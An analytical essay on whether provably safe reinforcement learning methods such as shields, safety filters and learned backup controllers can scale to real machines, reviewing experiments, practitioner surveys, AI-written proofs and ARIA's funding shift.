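Verifying the filter is more promising than verifying the network. The NP-completeness of neural network verification is the best-known theoretical objection, but it is a weak one against shields and backup controllers because their proofs do not depend on the network's size.

A safety filter reduces performance when engineers can only prove a conservative backup. Suppose a car's sensors can see 60 metres ahead and its proven backup brakes at 5 m/s². The car can travel at up to √(2 × 5 × 60), or about 24 m/s, and still stop for anything that appears at the edge of its sensor range. If engineers have only proved a backup that brakes at 2.5 m/s², the limit drops to about 17 m/s. Both versions are equally safe in the model, but journeys at the lower limit take about 40% longer. A better learned policy cannot recover that time, because the filter will not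 let it go faster.

Yun and colleagues write that hand-designed backups typically recover only a small part of the largest possible safe set, which is why they train theirs. Running the backup for longer also enlarges the set, but it gives the filter more constraints to solve at every step. Their theorem shows that the resulting policy is the best of those that the backup can certify, which may not be the best safe policy.

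Some of this loss is avoidable even where a theorem seems to require it. Heck and colleagues proved that no shield can guarantee safety and also permit every safe policy. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by making the agent commit, before each move, to how it divides a budget of permitted risk among the states it might reach next. In Heck and colleagues' example of two rooms with fatal doors, the agent is equally likely to enter either room and has a budget of 50%. It can therefore assign 100% to one room and nothing to the other, but not 100% to both. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, relative to the model, their shield permits every safe policy and no unsafe one.

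Heck's theorem still holds, but it applies only to shields with no information about the agent's plans. A designer who can obtain that information faces a different problem. Impossibility results often depend on such assumptions, which are worth checking before giving up on an approach.

### Where the comparison with software breaks down

The language standard and the processor manual define what a program means. A C program that adds two numbers has a definite result, and a chip that returns a different one is defective. No such document defines how wind behaves, so someone has to write a model of it, and if the wind behaves differently, the model is wrong.

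Software proofs also depend on assumptions about hardware, as the seL4 team saw with a faulty development board. Chip makers work hard to make those assumptions true, but many of the assumptions in a proof about a drone concern the weather, which the drone's makers can't control.

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) describes an experiment that shows the difference. A small quadrotor flew under a learning controller, with a safety controller ready to take over at the edge of a computed safe set. According to the model, which allowed for limited disturbance, the safety controller could always keep the quadrotor off the ground. About 45 seconds into the flight, the researchers switched on a fan on the floor, and the quadrotor struck the ground repeatedly. The fan was angled slightly upwards, so its effect grew as the quadrotor came lower.

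The mathematics was correct. The quadrotor would have stayed in the air under any disturbance within the assumed limits, but the fan's disturbance exceeded them. A better theorem prover would not have prevented the crash, because it would only have checked the same result faster.

#### Allowing for more disturbance

One reply is to assume wider limits, as Ammann recommends. This can be cheap at first and then suddenly very expensive. Suppose a drone's rotors can slow its descent at up to 4 m/s², and a downdraught can take away up to d of that. A drone that is sinking at 2 m/s then needs this much height to stop:

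height = 2² / (2 × (4 − d))

If d is 1 m/s², the drone needs 67 centimetres of height. If d is 3, it needs 2 metres, which would rule out most indoor work. If d is 4, no height is enough, and the safe set contains no state in which the drone is sinking. The designer therefore needs a limit that is high enough to hold and low enough to be useful, and only measurement can show whether one exists.

#### Learning the model from data

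Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use recorded transitions to compute a range for each unknown probability, and build a shield that is safe for every value in those ranges. The ranges contain the true probabilities with high confidence, so the shield is safe in the real environment with the same confidence.

Suppose the wind pushed a drone into the wall on 3 of 100 recorded passes, and a shield may allow a pass only if the risk of collision is at most 5%. A shield that used the simple estimate of 3% would allow the pass. But the data only establish with 95% confidence that the risk is below about 7.6%, so a shield that accounts for this uncertainty would block it. With 300 collisions in 10,000 passes, the upper limit falls to about 3.3%, and the second shield would allow the pass too. In experiments, shields built on simple estimates sometimes violated the safety requirement, while those that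 accounted for uncertainty became less restrictive as the data grew.

This works well when the probabilities are unknown, but it needs a lot of data when accidents are rare. An event that never occurs in 100,000 trials could still have a probability of 3 in 100,000. The same arithmetic makes road testing slow. The designer also needs enough data for every relevant state and action, and the guarantee covers only the process that produced the data. If the recordings come from a simulator, the guarantee covers only the simulator, and if the fan was off during recording, it does not cover operation with the fan on.

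#### Checking the model during operation

The quadrotor researchers tested a remedy of this kind in a second version of the experiment. The software compared the quadrotor's motion with the model's predictions as it flew. It detected the fan's airflow near the floor and triggered the safety controller, which kept the quadrotor out of that region. A later paper, *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021), describes this reaction as fast but overly conservative, because the software retreated to a smaller part of the original safe set instead of computing a new one for the windy conditions.

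It worked because the fan's effect built up gradually, so the quadrotor met a weak form of it while it still had height to spare. A car on an icy road may get no such warning. While it cruises at 20 m/s, a model that assumes good brakes and one that assumes bad brakes predict the same motion. Their predictions differ only when the car brakes. If it first brakes 40 metres from the obstacle but needs 67 metres to stop, the check detects the error 27 metres too late. The car could test its brakes lightly every few minutes, but the road may change between tests.

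A runtime check doesn't require the model to be right, only that any error becomes visible early enough for the backup to keep the system safe. Engineers can sometimes justify this weaker assumption for a particular machine. It is plausible for wind near a floor but false for a child behind a parked van, who may come into view too late for the backup to prevent a collision.

### Sorting the obstacles

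A proven limit will not go away, although designers may be able to avoid the problem it applies to. Current costs can fall with better methods, more computing power or more labour. A third kind of obstacle is a missing model, where a proof technique may be ready but nobody has a description of the environment that is accurate and narrow enough to use.

| Obstacle | Kind | Way round it |
|---|---|---|
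| Fast, exact verification of every ReLU network | Proven limit, if NP-complete problems have no fast solution | Verify small networks, or prove a filter |
| Exact answers for all partly hidden or distributed environments | Proven limit | Conservative shields |
| A limit on total risk that leaves every safe policy alone, without knowledge of the agent's plans | Proven limit | Make the agent declare how it will use its risk budget |
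| Safe sets for machines with more than about six state variables | Proven limit for full grids, present cost for other methods | Independent parts, backup manoeuvres |
| Shields for models with trillions of states | Present cost | Simpler models |
| Speed or freedom lost to a cautious backup | Present cost | Better backups |
| Limits on friction, wind and wear | Missing model, often obtainable | Measurement, with a margin |
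| Limits on what pedestrians and other drivers will do | Missing model, perhaps unobtainable in a useful form | Separate people from machines, or accept a weaker guarantee |

The proven limits are weaker evidence that formal safe reinforcement learning cannot scale than people often assume, because designers can work around each of them. The missing models are much stronger evidence, but only for some machines. An engineer can measure how far a factory robot's arm travels after an emergency stop and add a 20% margin. No comparable measurement can produce a limit on a pedestrian's next step that always holds and still lets traffic move.

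It is harder to say whether the costs show that the method cannot scale or that adoption is slow. If a shield is technically possible but would make a delivery drone 40% slower, and a company declines to use it, we could call the method infeasible or say that the company doesn't want a feasible method. The choice depends on how much performance can be lost before a guarantee stops being useful, and complexity theory has no bearing on that.

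## How large the systems with proven guarantees have become

If the obstacles are mostly practical, newer experiments should prove safety for larger systems with less loss of performance. Researchers measure the size of a continuously moving machine by its number of state variables, such as a drone's height and speed, and the size of a shield by the number of separate states in its environment model.

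### The baseline from 2022

Krasowski and colleagues ran the first experiment to compare all the main ways of correcting unsafe actions, which they first posted in 2022. They simulated a pendulum with two state variables that has to balance upright, and a drone that moves only in a vertical plane and has to hover at a fixed point. The drone has six state variables: two for position, two for velocity, and its tilt and rate of tilt.

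The experiments tested three safeguards based on the same control-invariant set. One replaced an unsafe action with a random safe one, another moved it to the nearest safe one, and the third let the learner choose only from safe actions. Across five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each, no protected learner left the safe set. The unprotected learners still violated the limits after training had converged.

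Protecting the learners did not reduce their reward in these tests. Learners whose unsafe actions were replaced with safe ones, with a small penalty each time, earned slightly more than the average unprotected learner. But the task made this easy, because the drone earned the most by hovering at a point inside the safe set.

The proof allowed for limited random pushes on the drone, but it used equations simplified for flight close to hovering. Krasowski and colleagues could not extend their implementation to much larger systems because it had to describe the safe set as a list of flat faces, and finding those faces requires too much computation as variables are added. They did not think small models were a serious weakness in themselves. Engineers often describe a complicated machine with a few variables and add a disturbance large enough to cover everything they left out.

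### Ten variables with a learned backup

In June 2026 Yun and colleagues presented PS2-RL, which proves safety for a simulated drone with ten state variables. It builds on the backup manoeuvre described earlier, in which the controller repeatedly simulates ahead to check that it could still reach a small set of states known to be safe.

The method has two training phases. Before the first, an engineer picks a steady condition, such as driving straight down the middle of a lane at 5 m/s, and designs a simple linear controller that provably holds the vehicle near it. The states that this controller can hold form the small safe set. A neural network then learns to get there from elsewhere. If it arrives after N steps without an accident, its score is

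βᴺ

where β is slightly below 1. If it has an accident or never arrives, it scores zero. With β at 0.99, arriving in 50 steps scores 0.61 and arriving in 100 scores 0.37, so the network learns to arrive safely first of all, and then to arrive quickly.

Nobody has to prove anything about this network. If it has learned badly and steers into the barrier from half the positions on the road, the simulation shows this for each of those positions, so they don't count as recoverable and the controller stays out of them. A bad backup therefore restricts where the vehicle can go without making it less safe, provided the vehicle starts in a recoverable state.

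In the second phase, another network learns the actual task. A projection layer changes its output to the closest permitted command, as an ordinary safety filter does. But here the learning algorithm can calculate how a small change in the network's output would change the corrected command, so the network learns to perform the task well with the layer in place.

Yun and colleagues tested the effects of the layer and of training with it. When they removed the layer after training, the drone broke its height limit in every episode. When they trained a network without the layer and added it afterwards, the drone was always safe but followed its path 41% to 45% less accurately. So the layer provided all of the safety, and training with it recovered much of the lost performance.

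#### Results

In both test tasks, the requested path left the area where the vehicle was allowed to go, which makes them harder than hovering. In the first, a simplified car with three variables (sideways position, speed and heading) had to follow a curve that swings 2.5 metres to either side while staying within 1.8 metres of the centre. In the second, the drone had to fly a vertical loop that peaks at 3.5 metres while staying under a 3-metre ceiling. Each method had ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes per run. The errors below are typical distances from the requested path.

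| Method | Car: safe episodes | Car: sideways error | Drone: safe episodes | Drone: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| CBF-RL (barrier function) | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
| Large penalty, no proof | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
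| Small penalty, no proof | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |

A car that followed the curve perfectly within the 1.8-metre limit, and drove along the limit wherever the curve went beyond it, would have an error of about 0.35 metres. PS2-RL therefore lost little more accuracy than the limit requires.

Two other proven methods, CBF-RL and model predictive shielding, also kept the drone safe, without any violations when there were ten variables. Model predictive shielding dates from 2021 and switches to a backup when the next step would make recovery impossible. PS2-RL flew the drone better, with an error 70% smaller than that of model predictive shielding, even though Yun and colleagues gave the older method more time to recover.

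The large penalty kept the car safe in all 10,000 episodes, although it carries no proof of safety. With the penalty, the drone went over the ceiling in about one episode in a thousand, by at most 4 millimetres, and flew more accurately than with either of the older proven methods. An engineer choosing between those methods and a penalty could reasonably have chosen the penalty, which fits the low-demand reading. With PS2-RL, the drone flew about twice as accurately as with the penalty, so accuracy is no longer a reason to choose the penalty, at least in simulation.

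Model predictive shielding belongs to the family of provably safe methods, but it violated its safety constraint in 2.2% of the car's episodes, once by 67 centimetres. Yun and colleagues attribute the violations to the fact that the controller in the test could change its command only at fixed intervals. PS2-RL's guarantee also depends on such details. The method checks the simulated recovery at a finite number of moments, and its guarantee for the time in between requires smooth equations and a fast enough controller.

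#### How much further it could go

Most of the computing goes into the constraints that the layer has to satisfy. The drone task has 110. The ceiling accounts for 101, one for each point along the simulated recovery, and the others cover arrival in the small safe set and the limits on the four inputs. When Yun and colleagues added a wall on either side, the total rose to 312. The drone remained safe in every episode, training time rose from 12.75 to 14.38 hours, and each decision took 0.82 milliseconds instead of 0.62 on a data-centre graphics processor.

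More state variables would also be feasible. The computation for the most demanding step that depends on them grows with the cube of their number, so doubling the variables multiplies it by eight. With a full grid, the computation would grow exponentially with the number of variables.

It is less certain that the learned backup would stay good. Yun and colleagues could compare the car's recoverable states with the largest possible safe set because the car has only three variables. In a cross-section, the backup covered 98% of that set when given a longer time to recover. For the drone, they could only compare two backups. Among states relevant to the task, the learned backup recovered from 84% and the hand-designed one from 60%. Some of the 16% from which the learned backup did not recover may be states from which recovery is impossible.

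PS2-RL's main limits are its assumptions. It needs exact, deterministic equations of motion, or a simulator that supplies equivalent information. The simulations leave out wind, sensor error and wear, and Yun and colleagues have not yet tested the method on hardware. The simulated drone is also simpler than a real one, because the controller commands rates of rotation directly, as if the motors could produce them instantly.

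### Shields with probabilities

Shields, by contrast, use models that already include chance events. It is hard to limit the total risk of a whole run without blocking nearly every action.

Heck and colleagues do this by starting with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then adding exceptions one at a time. When the agent proposes a riskier action, the software records the action and everything that led up to it. It then calculates the highest risk that any agent could cause if the shield permitted this action as well as all earlier exceptions. If that risk is within the limit, the shield makes the exception permanent.

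The shield may add exceptions only between runs. In the example where two rooms each have a fatal door and the risk of death is limited to 50%, the shield may permit the fatal door in either room, but not both. If it could update during a run, it would permit the door in whichever room the agent entered, and the agent would always die.

The largest of the four test models describes a delivery drone and has 87,000 states. Without a shield, an agent optimized only for deliveries had a 91% probability of crashing. The cautious shield prevented all crashes but allowed only 16% of the agent's actions. The table gives the results for the version that learns its exceptions while the agent operates.

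| Limit on crash risk | Measured crash risk | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19.7% | 73% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 25% |
| 1% | 0% | 16% |

With a limit of 20%, the shield gave the agent much more freedom than the cautious shield did, but with a limit of 1% it gave no more. Few customers would accept a drone that crashes on one run in five, so at realistic limits the shield still greatly reduced performance in this test. An agent trained to avoid risk did far better, since the cautious shield already allowed 99% of its actions.

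All of this assumes that the designer knows every probability in the model exactly. A shielding method that Edwin Hamel-De le Court and two co-authors published in 2025 had the same requirement. In 2026, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues replaced the exact probabilities with ranges estimated from data, as described in the previous section. Their largest safety model has 4,950 states, far fewer than the 87,000 mentioned above, but the method is an advance because the designer no longer needs to know the exact probabilities.

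The tests were still lenient. Four of the six allowed a violation in up to half of all runs. The strictest allowed a violation in one run in a hundred, but Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimated the success rate from only 15 episodes at a time. That is too few to confirm by observation that the limit was met, so the case for safety depends on the theorem.

#### Shields without a complete model

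The same experiments included a version in which the designer doesn't even know which outcomes are possible. Because data alone can never rule out an outcome that nobody has seen, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume that every possible outcome has at least some minimum probability, such as 1%. Once the data establish that the observed outcomes account for more than 99% of the total probability, the assumption rules out any others.

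This takes a lot of data. One test uses a grid of 225 cells with five actions, or 1,125 combinations of cell and action. At 20,000 samples per combination, the upper end of the range tested, the shield needs 22.5 million moves. A simulator can produce these quickly, but a robot making one move per second would need about 260 days and would have to try every dangerous action thousands of times. With too few samples, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the specification.

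Other researchers learn the safety model while the agent trains, but Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that such shields generally have no guarantee for a finite amount of data. In 2019, Nathan Fulton and André Platzer published an approach that uses several candidate models and is safe if at least one of them is correct. Users don't need to know which model is correct, but someone still has to write it. Fulton and Platzer tested the approach on adaptive cruise control.

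#### Billions of states

None of these models comes near the billions of states that Könighofer and her co-authors say current methods can handle, but the claim is computationally plausible. Heck and colleagues needed less than a second to calculate the basic risks for 87,000 states. A billion states is about 11,500 times as many, so if the time grew in proportion, the calculation would take at most a little over three hours. Storing one risk per state would take about 4 gigabytes.

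State counts also depend heavily on what the designer leaves out, so the same shield can accurately be described as covering a very large system or a small one. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested a shield on a version of Pac-Man with one ghost and up to 28 coins. The complete game has more than a trillion states, because each coin may or may not have been collected. Coins don't affect whether the ghost catches the player, so the safety model omits them and has only 4,624 states.

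A model of a real delivery drone can likewise leave out the parcel's contents, which rarely affect the risk of a crash. But the designer has to judge correctly which details are irrelevant. A heavy parcel lengthens the stopping distance, so a model that ignores its weight could classify an unsafe move as safe.

### Tests on physical machines

Few researchers have used these methods outside simulation. Krasowski and colleagues surveyed dozens of publications and found limited real-world applications. They describe one physical demonstration from 2023, in which Niklas Kochdumper and colleagues ran a provably safe learning controller on an F1TENTH car, a one-tenth-scale racing car. Its safety proof allowed for nonlinear motion and bounded disturbances, so it covered more demanding conditions than the proof for PS2-RL.

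The quadrotor that struck the floor when researchers switched on a fan is an earlier case, from 2017. Its safe set involved only two variables, height and vertical speed. The test was more useful than many larger simulations because it revealed a disturbance that the model did not allow for, which no simulation based on the same model could have done.

Lizhi Yang and colleagues tested CBF-RL on a humanoid robot that avoided obstacles and climbed stairs. They used a barrier function as a filter to correct the robot's actions during training, then removed the filter for the physical tests. The robot had learned to act more safely, but no proof covered its actions without the filter. The result is promising for safe training but is only weak evidence about formal guarantees on large machines.

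These are supervised trials, the second of the four degrees of adoption. They show that a controller with proven guarantees can run on real equipment, but they lack the months of operation that the makers of cooling systems and balloons reported for controllers without such guarantees.

### What the verification competitions add

Research papers usually test a new method on problems its inventors chose. Two yearly competitions are a useful check because different teams work on the same problems, some of which return every year.

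VNN-COMP, a competition that started in 2020, is for tools that verify a neural network in isolation. Each tool receives a network and a property, and must either prove the property or find an input that violates it within a time limit. α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2025. The regular problems include the ACAS Xu networks, on which Katz and colleagues often needed hours to check one property in 2017. The best tools now settle nearly all of the 186 standard questions about these networks within a limit of about two minutes each. Other problems involve image classifiers with millions of parameters.

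This is the clearest progress in the record, because the time needed to answer the same questions about the same networks fell. But these proofs concern single decisions. For example, they show whether a tiny change to a picture could change the label a classifier gives it.

The other competition, part of an event called ARCH-COMP, deals with networks that control a simulated machine. Tools have to bound every state that the machine could reach from a given set of starting points. The largest of the long-standing problems have 12 state variables. In one of them, a quadrotor must climb to a set height and stay there for the rest of a five-second run. Most of the controllers have a few hundred neurons or fewer. Tools have solved the quadrotor problem, so a proof about a learned controller with no filter is possible at this size. The proof covers only one network, one set of starting points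 and five seconds, whereas the guarantee from a filter with a control-invariant set has no time limit.

### Whether the frontier is moving

The table puts the main experiments on learning controllers in date order.

| Year | Experiment | Size | What the proof takes as known | Physical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Quadrotor with fan | 2 variables | Equations, limit on disturbance | Yes |
| 2022 | Krasowski and colleagues | 6 variables | Simplified equations, limit on disturbance | No |
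| 2023 | Kochdumper and colleagues | Small racing car | Equations, limit on disturbance | Yes |
| 2026 | Heck and colleagues | 87,000 states | Every probability | No |
| 2026 | Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | 4,950 states | States and actions, with samples for each pair | No |
| 2026 | Yun and colleagues | 10 variables | Exact equations, no disturbance | No |

The growth of the continuous systems in the table, from two variables to ten in nine years, is a misleading measure of progress. Part of it came with a stronger assumption, since the proof for six variables allowed for random disturbances and the proof for ten does not. Model predictive shielding, which was five years old by then, could also handle the ten-variable drone. The number of variables may reflect which problems researchers chose more than what their methods could do.

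Other changes are easier to defend as progress. PS2-RL greatly reduced the loss of performance on a fixed task, and the robust shields removed the need for exact probabilities. But each was an improvement in only one respect, and nobody has yet combined them. No experiment covered here combines ten variables, an uncertain model, a small loss of performance and a physical machine.

The three explanations make only somewhat different predictions. If the methods cannot scale, proofs should remain limited to small systems, or extend to larger ones only where researchers make stronger simplifying assumptions or accept a larger loss of performance. If adoption is slow, the systems should grow while the assumptions become weaker, and physical trials should follow within a few years. If there is little demand, research could advance just as quickly, but companies would not use the results even where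 they suited their own machines.

Safety guarantees now reduce performance less than they used to. This counts against the strongest version of the claim that the methods cannot scale, which holds that a safe controller for a machine of this size must be too cautious to use. It fits slow adoption and low demand about equally well. The shortage of physical tests fits all three explanations, since researchers may not have had time since 2022, they may have tried and failed without publishing, or nobody may have offered to pay for the tests.

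A larger number of variables would not settle the matter, because the extra variables usually describe the machine, while the missing knowledge is usually about its surroundings. A more detailed model of the braking car could go from two variables to ten by adding the temperature of each of the four brakes and the load on each of the four wheels. But if it still assumes that the road allows braking at 5 m/s², the guarantee will still fail on a wet road and the car will hit the obstacle.

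Extra variables can help if designers use them to model the surroundings. A model could treat the road's grip as a variable that changes within measured limits, or include a pedestrian's position and velocity. Each pedestrian adds four variables, which the newer methods might well be able to handle, but they would still need a limit on how fast the pedestrian can change direction. So a drone with the same ten variables that stayed under its ceiling outdoors, with a proof that covered measured gusts, would be better evidence against the infeasibility reading than a drone with fifty variables in still air.

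## What users and tool builders say holds the methods back

People who have tried to use formal methods can say where they got stuck, which published experiments rarely show. Most of the available accounts come from software engineers in safety-critical industries, and few concern learned controllers.

### A survey of 216 professionals

For *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2020) ran an online questionnaire from August 2017 to March 2019. They advertised it in online groups and mailing lists for engineers who build critical systems, and received 216 responses. Half the respondents had used formal methods as engineers or consultants, and 72% had used them in universities.

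Respondents rated each of the questionnaire's seven obstacles as no issue, a moderate challenge or a tough one. Scalability, meaning how well the methods cope with large and technically mixed systems, ranked as the toughest, followed by skills and education. Respondents who had used formal methods in practice were more likely to call scalability tough than those who hadn't.

"Tough" could describe a proof that nobody can do or one that takes too long, so this answer doesn't clearly support the infeasibility reading. Respondents as a group also planned to use formal methods more in every industry the survey named, so they can hardly have meant that the methods are useless on real systems.

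The ranking differed among respondents who planned to use the methods less. They found tool support and the transfer of results from a model to the real system to be tougher obstacles than skills.

Respondents had used formal methods least for dynamical systems, such as robots and vehicles, which change over time according to equations of motion. More of them planned to reduce that use than to increase it. Barrier functions are among the methods for such systems. Gleirscher and Marmsoler suggest that their sample contained few control engineers, or that the methods for dynamical systems are less developed and have poorer tools. Only the second explanation would be evidence against the methods.

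Regulators had little influence. Most respondents used formal methods out of private interest, and Gleirscher and Marmsoler note that safety standards don't require them even at the highest levels. Companies therefore seldom have to justify not using them.

In the early 1990s Stephen Austin and Graeme Parkin of Britain's National Physical Laboratory put similar questions to 444 people and got 111 responses. Many of the obstacles they found, including difficult notation and resistance to changing how teams work, were still there about 25 years later in the newer survey, although tools had improved. Scalability, the toughest obstacle in the newer survey, does not appear in the earlier one, perhaps because few people had yet tried anything large. If adoption is merely slow, some of the causes are long-standing.

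### Seven users of Dezyne

Chiari, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check on Formal Methods in Industry*, interviewed engineers who use Dezyne, a commercial tool for writing the control software inside machines. An engineer writes the software as components that exchange messages. A model checker then searches for faults such as deadlocks, and the tool generates the C or C++ code.

In their cruise control example, Dezyne proves in a few seconds that the software never leaves the throttle controller switched on while the driver is pressing a pedal. The proof does not cover the throttle controller itself, which holds the car's speed, so its programmer has to make sure that it behaves as the model assumes. A learned controller could replace it under the same condition.

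The seven interviewees worked at companies including ASML, Philips and Thermo Fisher Scientific. Four of them said that the approach scaled well. When the model checker could not handle a component, they split it into smaller ones, and one developer said he had always been able to get verification time down to minutes. They still wanted researchers to give scalability a high priority, probably because splitting takes time. All seven found complicated algorithms hard to express.

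Splitting a system works because engineers decide which messages pass between the components. They have less choice with a drone that must tilt to move sideways, because physics links the two motions.

One interviewee said the main problem was "Am I modelling the right thing?" Five of the seven interviewees (71%) thought that people could assess the quality of complex systems without formal methods, compared with 42% in a 2020 survey of more than 130 experts. So even satisfied users may see a formal tool as helpful but not necessary, which makes it more plausible that low demand explains the non-use.

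### How far to trust these answers

Gleirscher and Marmsoler estimate that their survey announcements could have reached up to 20,000 people, which puts the response rate at 1% to 2%. People interested in formal methods were presumably more likely to answer, so the survey probably missed engineers who looked at the methods once, decided that tests were enough and lost interest.

The questionnaire would also have had trouble detecting low demand. The seven obstacles it listed are all difficulties in using formal methods, and none of them is a lack of need for the methods. Respondents could add their own obstacles, and several mentioned cost and a lack of evidence for the benefits, but those answers can't be ranked against the seven that everyone rated.

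Stated plans are even weaker evidence. Respondents intended to use formal methods more. But Huang and colleagues found no rise in the rate of new verification projects, though their search ended in 2021.

The Dezyne study has a more obvious bias. The tool's maker, Verum, referred all seven interviewees, and one of the co-authors works there. Chiari and colleagues acknowledge that the referrals may have left out less enthusiastic users. Even in a random sample, four out of seven would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 18% to 90%.

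Both studies still help identify the kinds of problems users have. They can't establish how much each kind contributes to non-use, because that would require asking companies that considered a proof and decided against it.

### What the builders of a shielding tool say

Pranger and Könighofer, who discuss learned controllers, write that shielding has rarely been applied even in reinforcement learning research, and that the main obstacle has been a lack of software.

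Their group's earlier tool, Tempest, dates from 2021, and they know of no other tool that computes shields for probabilistic environments. Tempest ran from the command line and produced a table of permitted actions, while most reinforcement learning researchers work in Python. Anyone who wanted a shield had to write a program to read the table, connect it to the learning software and keep several C++ components working together.

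TempestPy, a new library by Pranger and Könighofer, connects to Gymnasium, a standard interface between a learning algorithm and its environment. This lets a user with a model add a shield in a few lines of code.

This diagnosis favours the adoption-lag reading, because a missing connection between two programs isn't evidence about whether the mathematics scales. Somebody usually builds such a connection once enough people want it. If its absence was the main obstacle, many more research papers should use shields within a year or two of the library's release in June 2026.

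The difficulty of connecting these tools to Python explains much less about why products don't use the methods. Connecting Tempest to Python might take a competent engineer a few weeks, and a company like Google would not have abandoned a valuable safety guarantee to save that much work. Tool builders also naturally tend to think the main obstacle is the lack of what their own tool provides.

#### The model is still the user's job

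Pranger and Könighofer call building the environment model, the second barrier they name, "a formidable challenge". The user has to write the model in PRISM, a specialised language that few reinforcement learning researchers know.

They released the library with MiniGridSafe, a set of small grid worlds with a program that generates the models automatically. In one, the agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava and has a 10% chance of slipping sideways. With shield thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, the agent earned high rewards early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in. In the other world, an opponent patrols the grid. The agent with a zero-risk shield quickly learned to reach the goal and avoid the opponent, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid it reliably.

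Automatic modelling works here because the grid world is a program. The tile's 10% chance of a slip is a number in the code, which the software can copy into the model. For a real floor, such as a wet loading bay, nobody can look that number up. Pranger and Könighofer plan similar translators for robotics simulators such as Isaac Lab. These would save a lot of work, but the guarantee would still cover only the simulator.

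The modelling barrier therefore combines two problems. The first is learning PRISM, which takes training, and AI could probably write much of the code, so this problem fits the adoption-lag reading. The second is finding a limit on how slippery the floor can get. This requires measurement, and some floors may have no useful limit, so it fits the infeasibility reading. The survey respondents who were losing interest in formal methods made the same two complaints, about tools and about the step from model to reality.

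Pranger and Könighofer say TempestPy is restricted to small state spaces because it stores every state of the model separately. They intend to add symbolic model checking, which represents whole groups of states with a single formula. For now, TempestPy, the tool that ordinary researchers can use, may handle far fewer than the billions of states that specialists can.

### Proofs written by AI

If the cost of writing proofs holds formal methods back, AI may soon remove that obstacle. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, forecasts that AI will bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. He notes that seL4 took about half a person-day of proof work per line of code, and guesses that only a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs. He argues that for most systems, the bugs are expected to cost less than the proofs that would remove them. Developers have even less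 incentive to write proofs because users bear most of the cost of the bugs.

Kleppmann considers proofs an especially good task for language models because mistakes do little harm: the proof checker rejects an invalid proof, and the model has to try again. A model can therefore be useful even if it usually fails. The best model's success rate on the Verina benchmark is 3.6%. If every attempt at every problem had that chance of success, independent of other attempts, 100 attempts per problem would complete about 97% of the proofs. The true gain from repetition is smaller because problems differ in difficulty and a model will fail some of them every time.

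Tegmark reported much better results later in 2025, especially for programs in Dafny. Willison (2025), a programmer who follows language models closely, adds that researchers at the software company JetBrains had promising results with three verification languages as early as March 2025. Stronger models have appeared since.

A success rate on separate tasks can still overstate how well the method works on a whole system. Suppose a safety filter consists of 50 functions, and a model has a 96% chance of proving each one independently. The model then has only a 13% chance of proving all 50, and on average it leaves two unproved. A specialist has to prove the rest, although this takes much less time than proving all 50.

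Kleppmann expects the difficulty to move to the specification, since the checker rejects an invalid proof but accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement. Suppose a specification says that a car stops in time whenever an obstacle is more than 40 metres away and less than 30 metres away. No distance meets both conditions, so every program satisfies the specification, including one that never brakes. An engineer would notice this mistake at once, but might miss the same contradiction spread over twenty pages of conditions that an AI system wrote.

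He thinks that reading and writing specifications is far easier than writing proofs, and that the last obstacle will be cultural, because engineers will take time to realise that the methods have become practical. That would be a short adoption lag. But his forecast is about software, and he does not discuss environment models.

### Where ARIA is spending its money

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme originally set out to close the gap in physical systems too. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine research teams were to develop quantitative safety guarantees for AI in safety-critical uses. ARIA planned a second, larger round of work on cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment.

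The programme then changed course because of faster AI progress. David Dalrymple, who directed it at the time, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he wanted its tools to cover software and hardware verification as well as the control of physical systems, partly because results come faster in information technology. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

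Under Ammann, his successor, the programme dropped the second call for cyber-physical applications and let existing projects run to their scheduled end. It now funds eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android phones. It also invites more teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while a separate team attacks the results. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, with a deadline of 31 October 2026.

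ARIA gave the pace of AI and the urgency of cyberattacks as its reasons for the change. It did not say that guarantees for physical systems had proved impossible, so the change is poor evidence that formal safe reinforcement learning cannot scale. But ARIA, which has money and believes strongly in the methods, will now produce fewer demonstrations on machines. If none appear by the time the programme ends in late 2027, that will be partly because ARIA funded other work.

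The choice shows which problems look easiest. A firewall interacts only with messages in a known format, so a proof about it needs very little physics. Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to transport, industrial processes and medical devices, and has left open whether to hold another call for applications in 2027.

### Which costs cheap proof would remove

A company has a reason to use a proof when

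B > M + S + P + A + L

where B is what the guarantee is worth to the company, M is the cost of obtaining a valid environment model, S the cost of the specification, P the cost of the proof, A the cost of getting assessors to accept it, and L the value of any performance lost to caution. Automated proof mainly reduces P.

Suppose a maker of warehouse robots values a guarantee at £800,000. The model would cost £300,000, the specification £100,000, the proof £500,000 and acceptance £100,000, with no loss of performance. The total is £1 million, so the company declines. If the proof were free, the total would fall to £500,000 and the company should go ahead. If it valued the guarantee at only £400,000, it would decline in both cases. These numbers are invented, but in general a free proof changes the decision only when the guarantee is worth more than the other costs combined and less than the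 total with the proof included.

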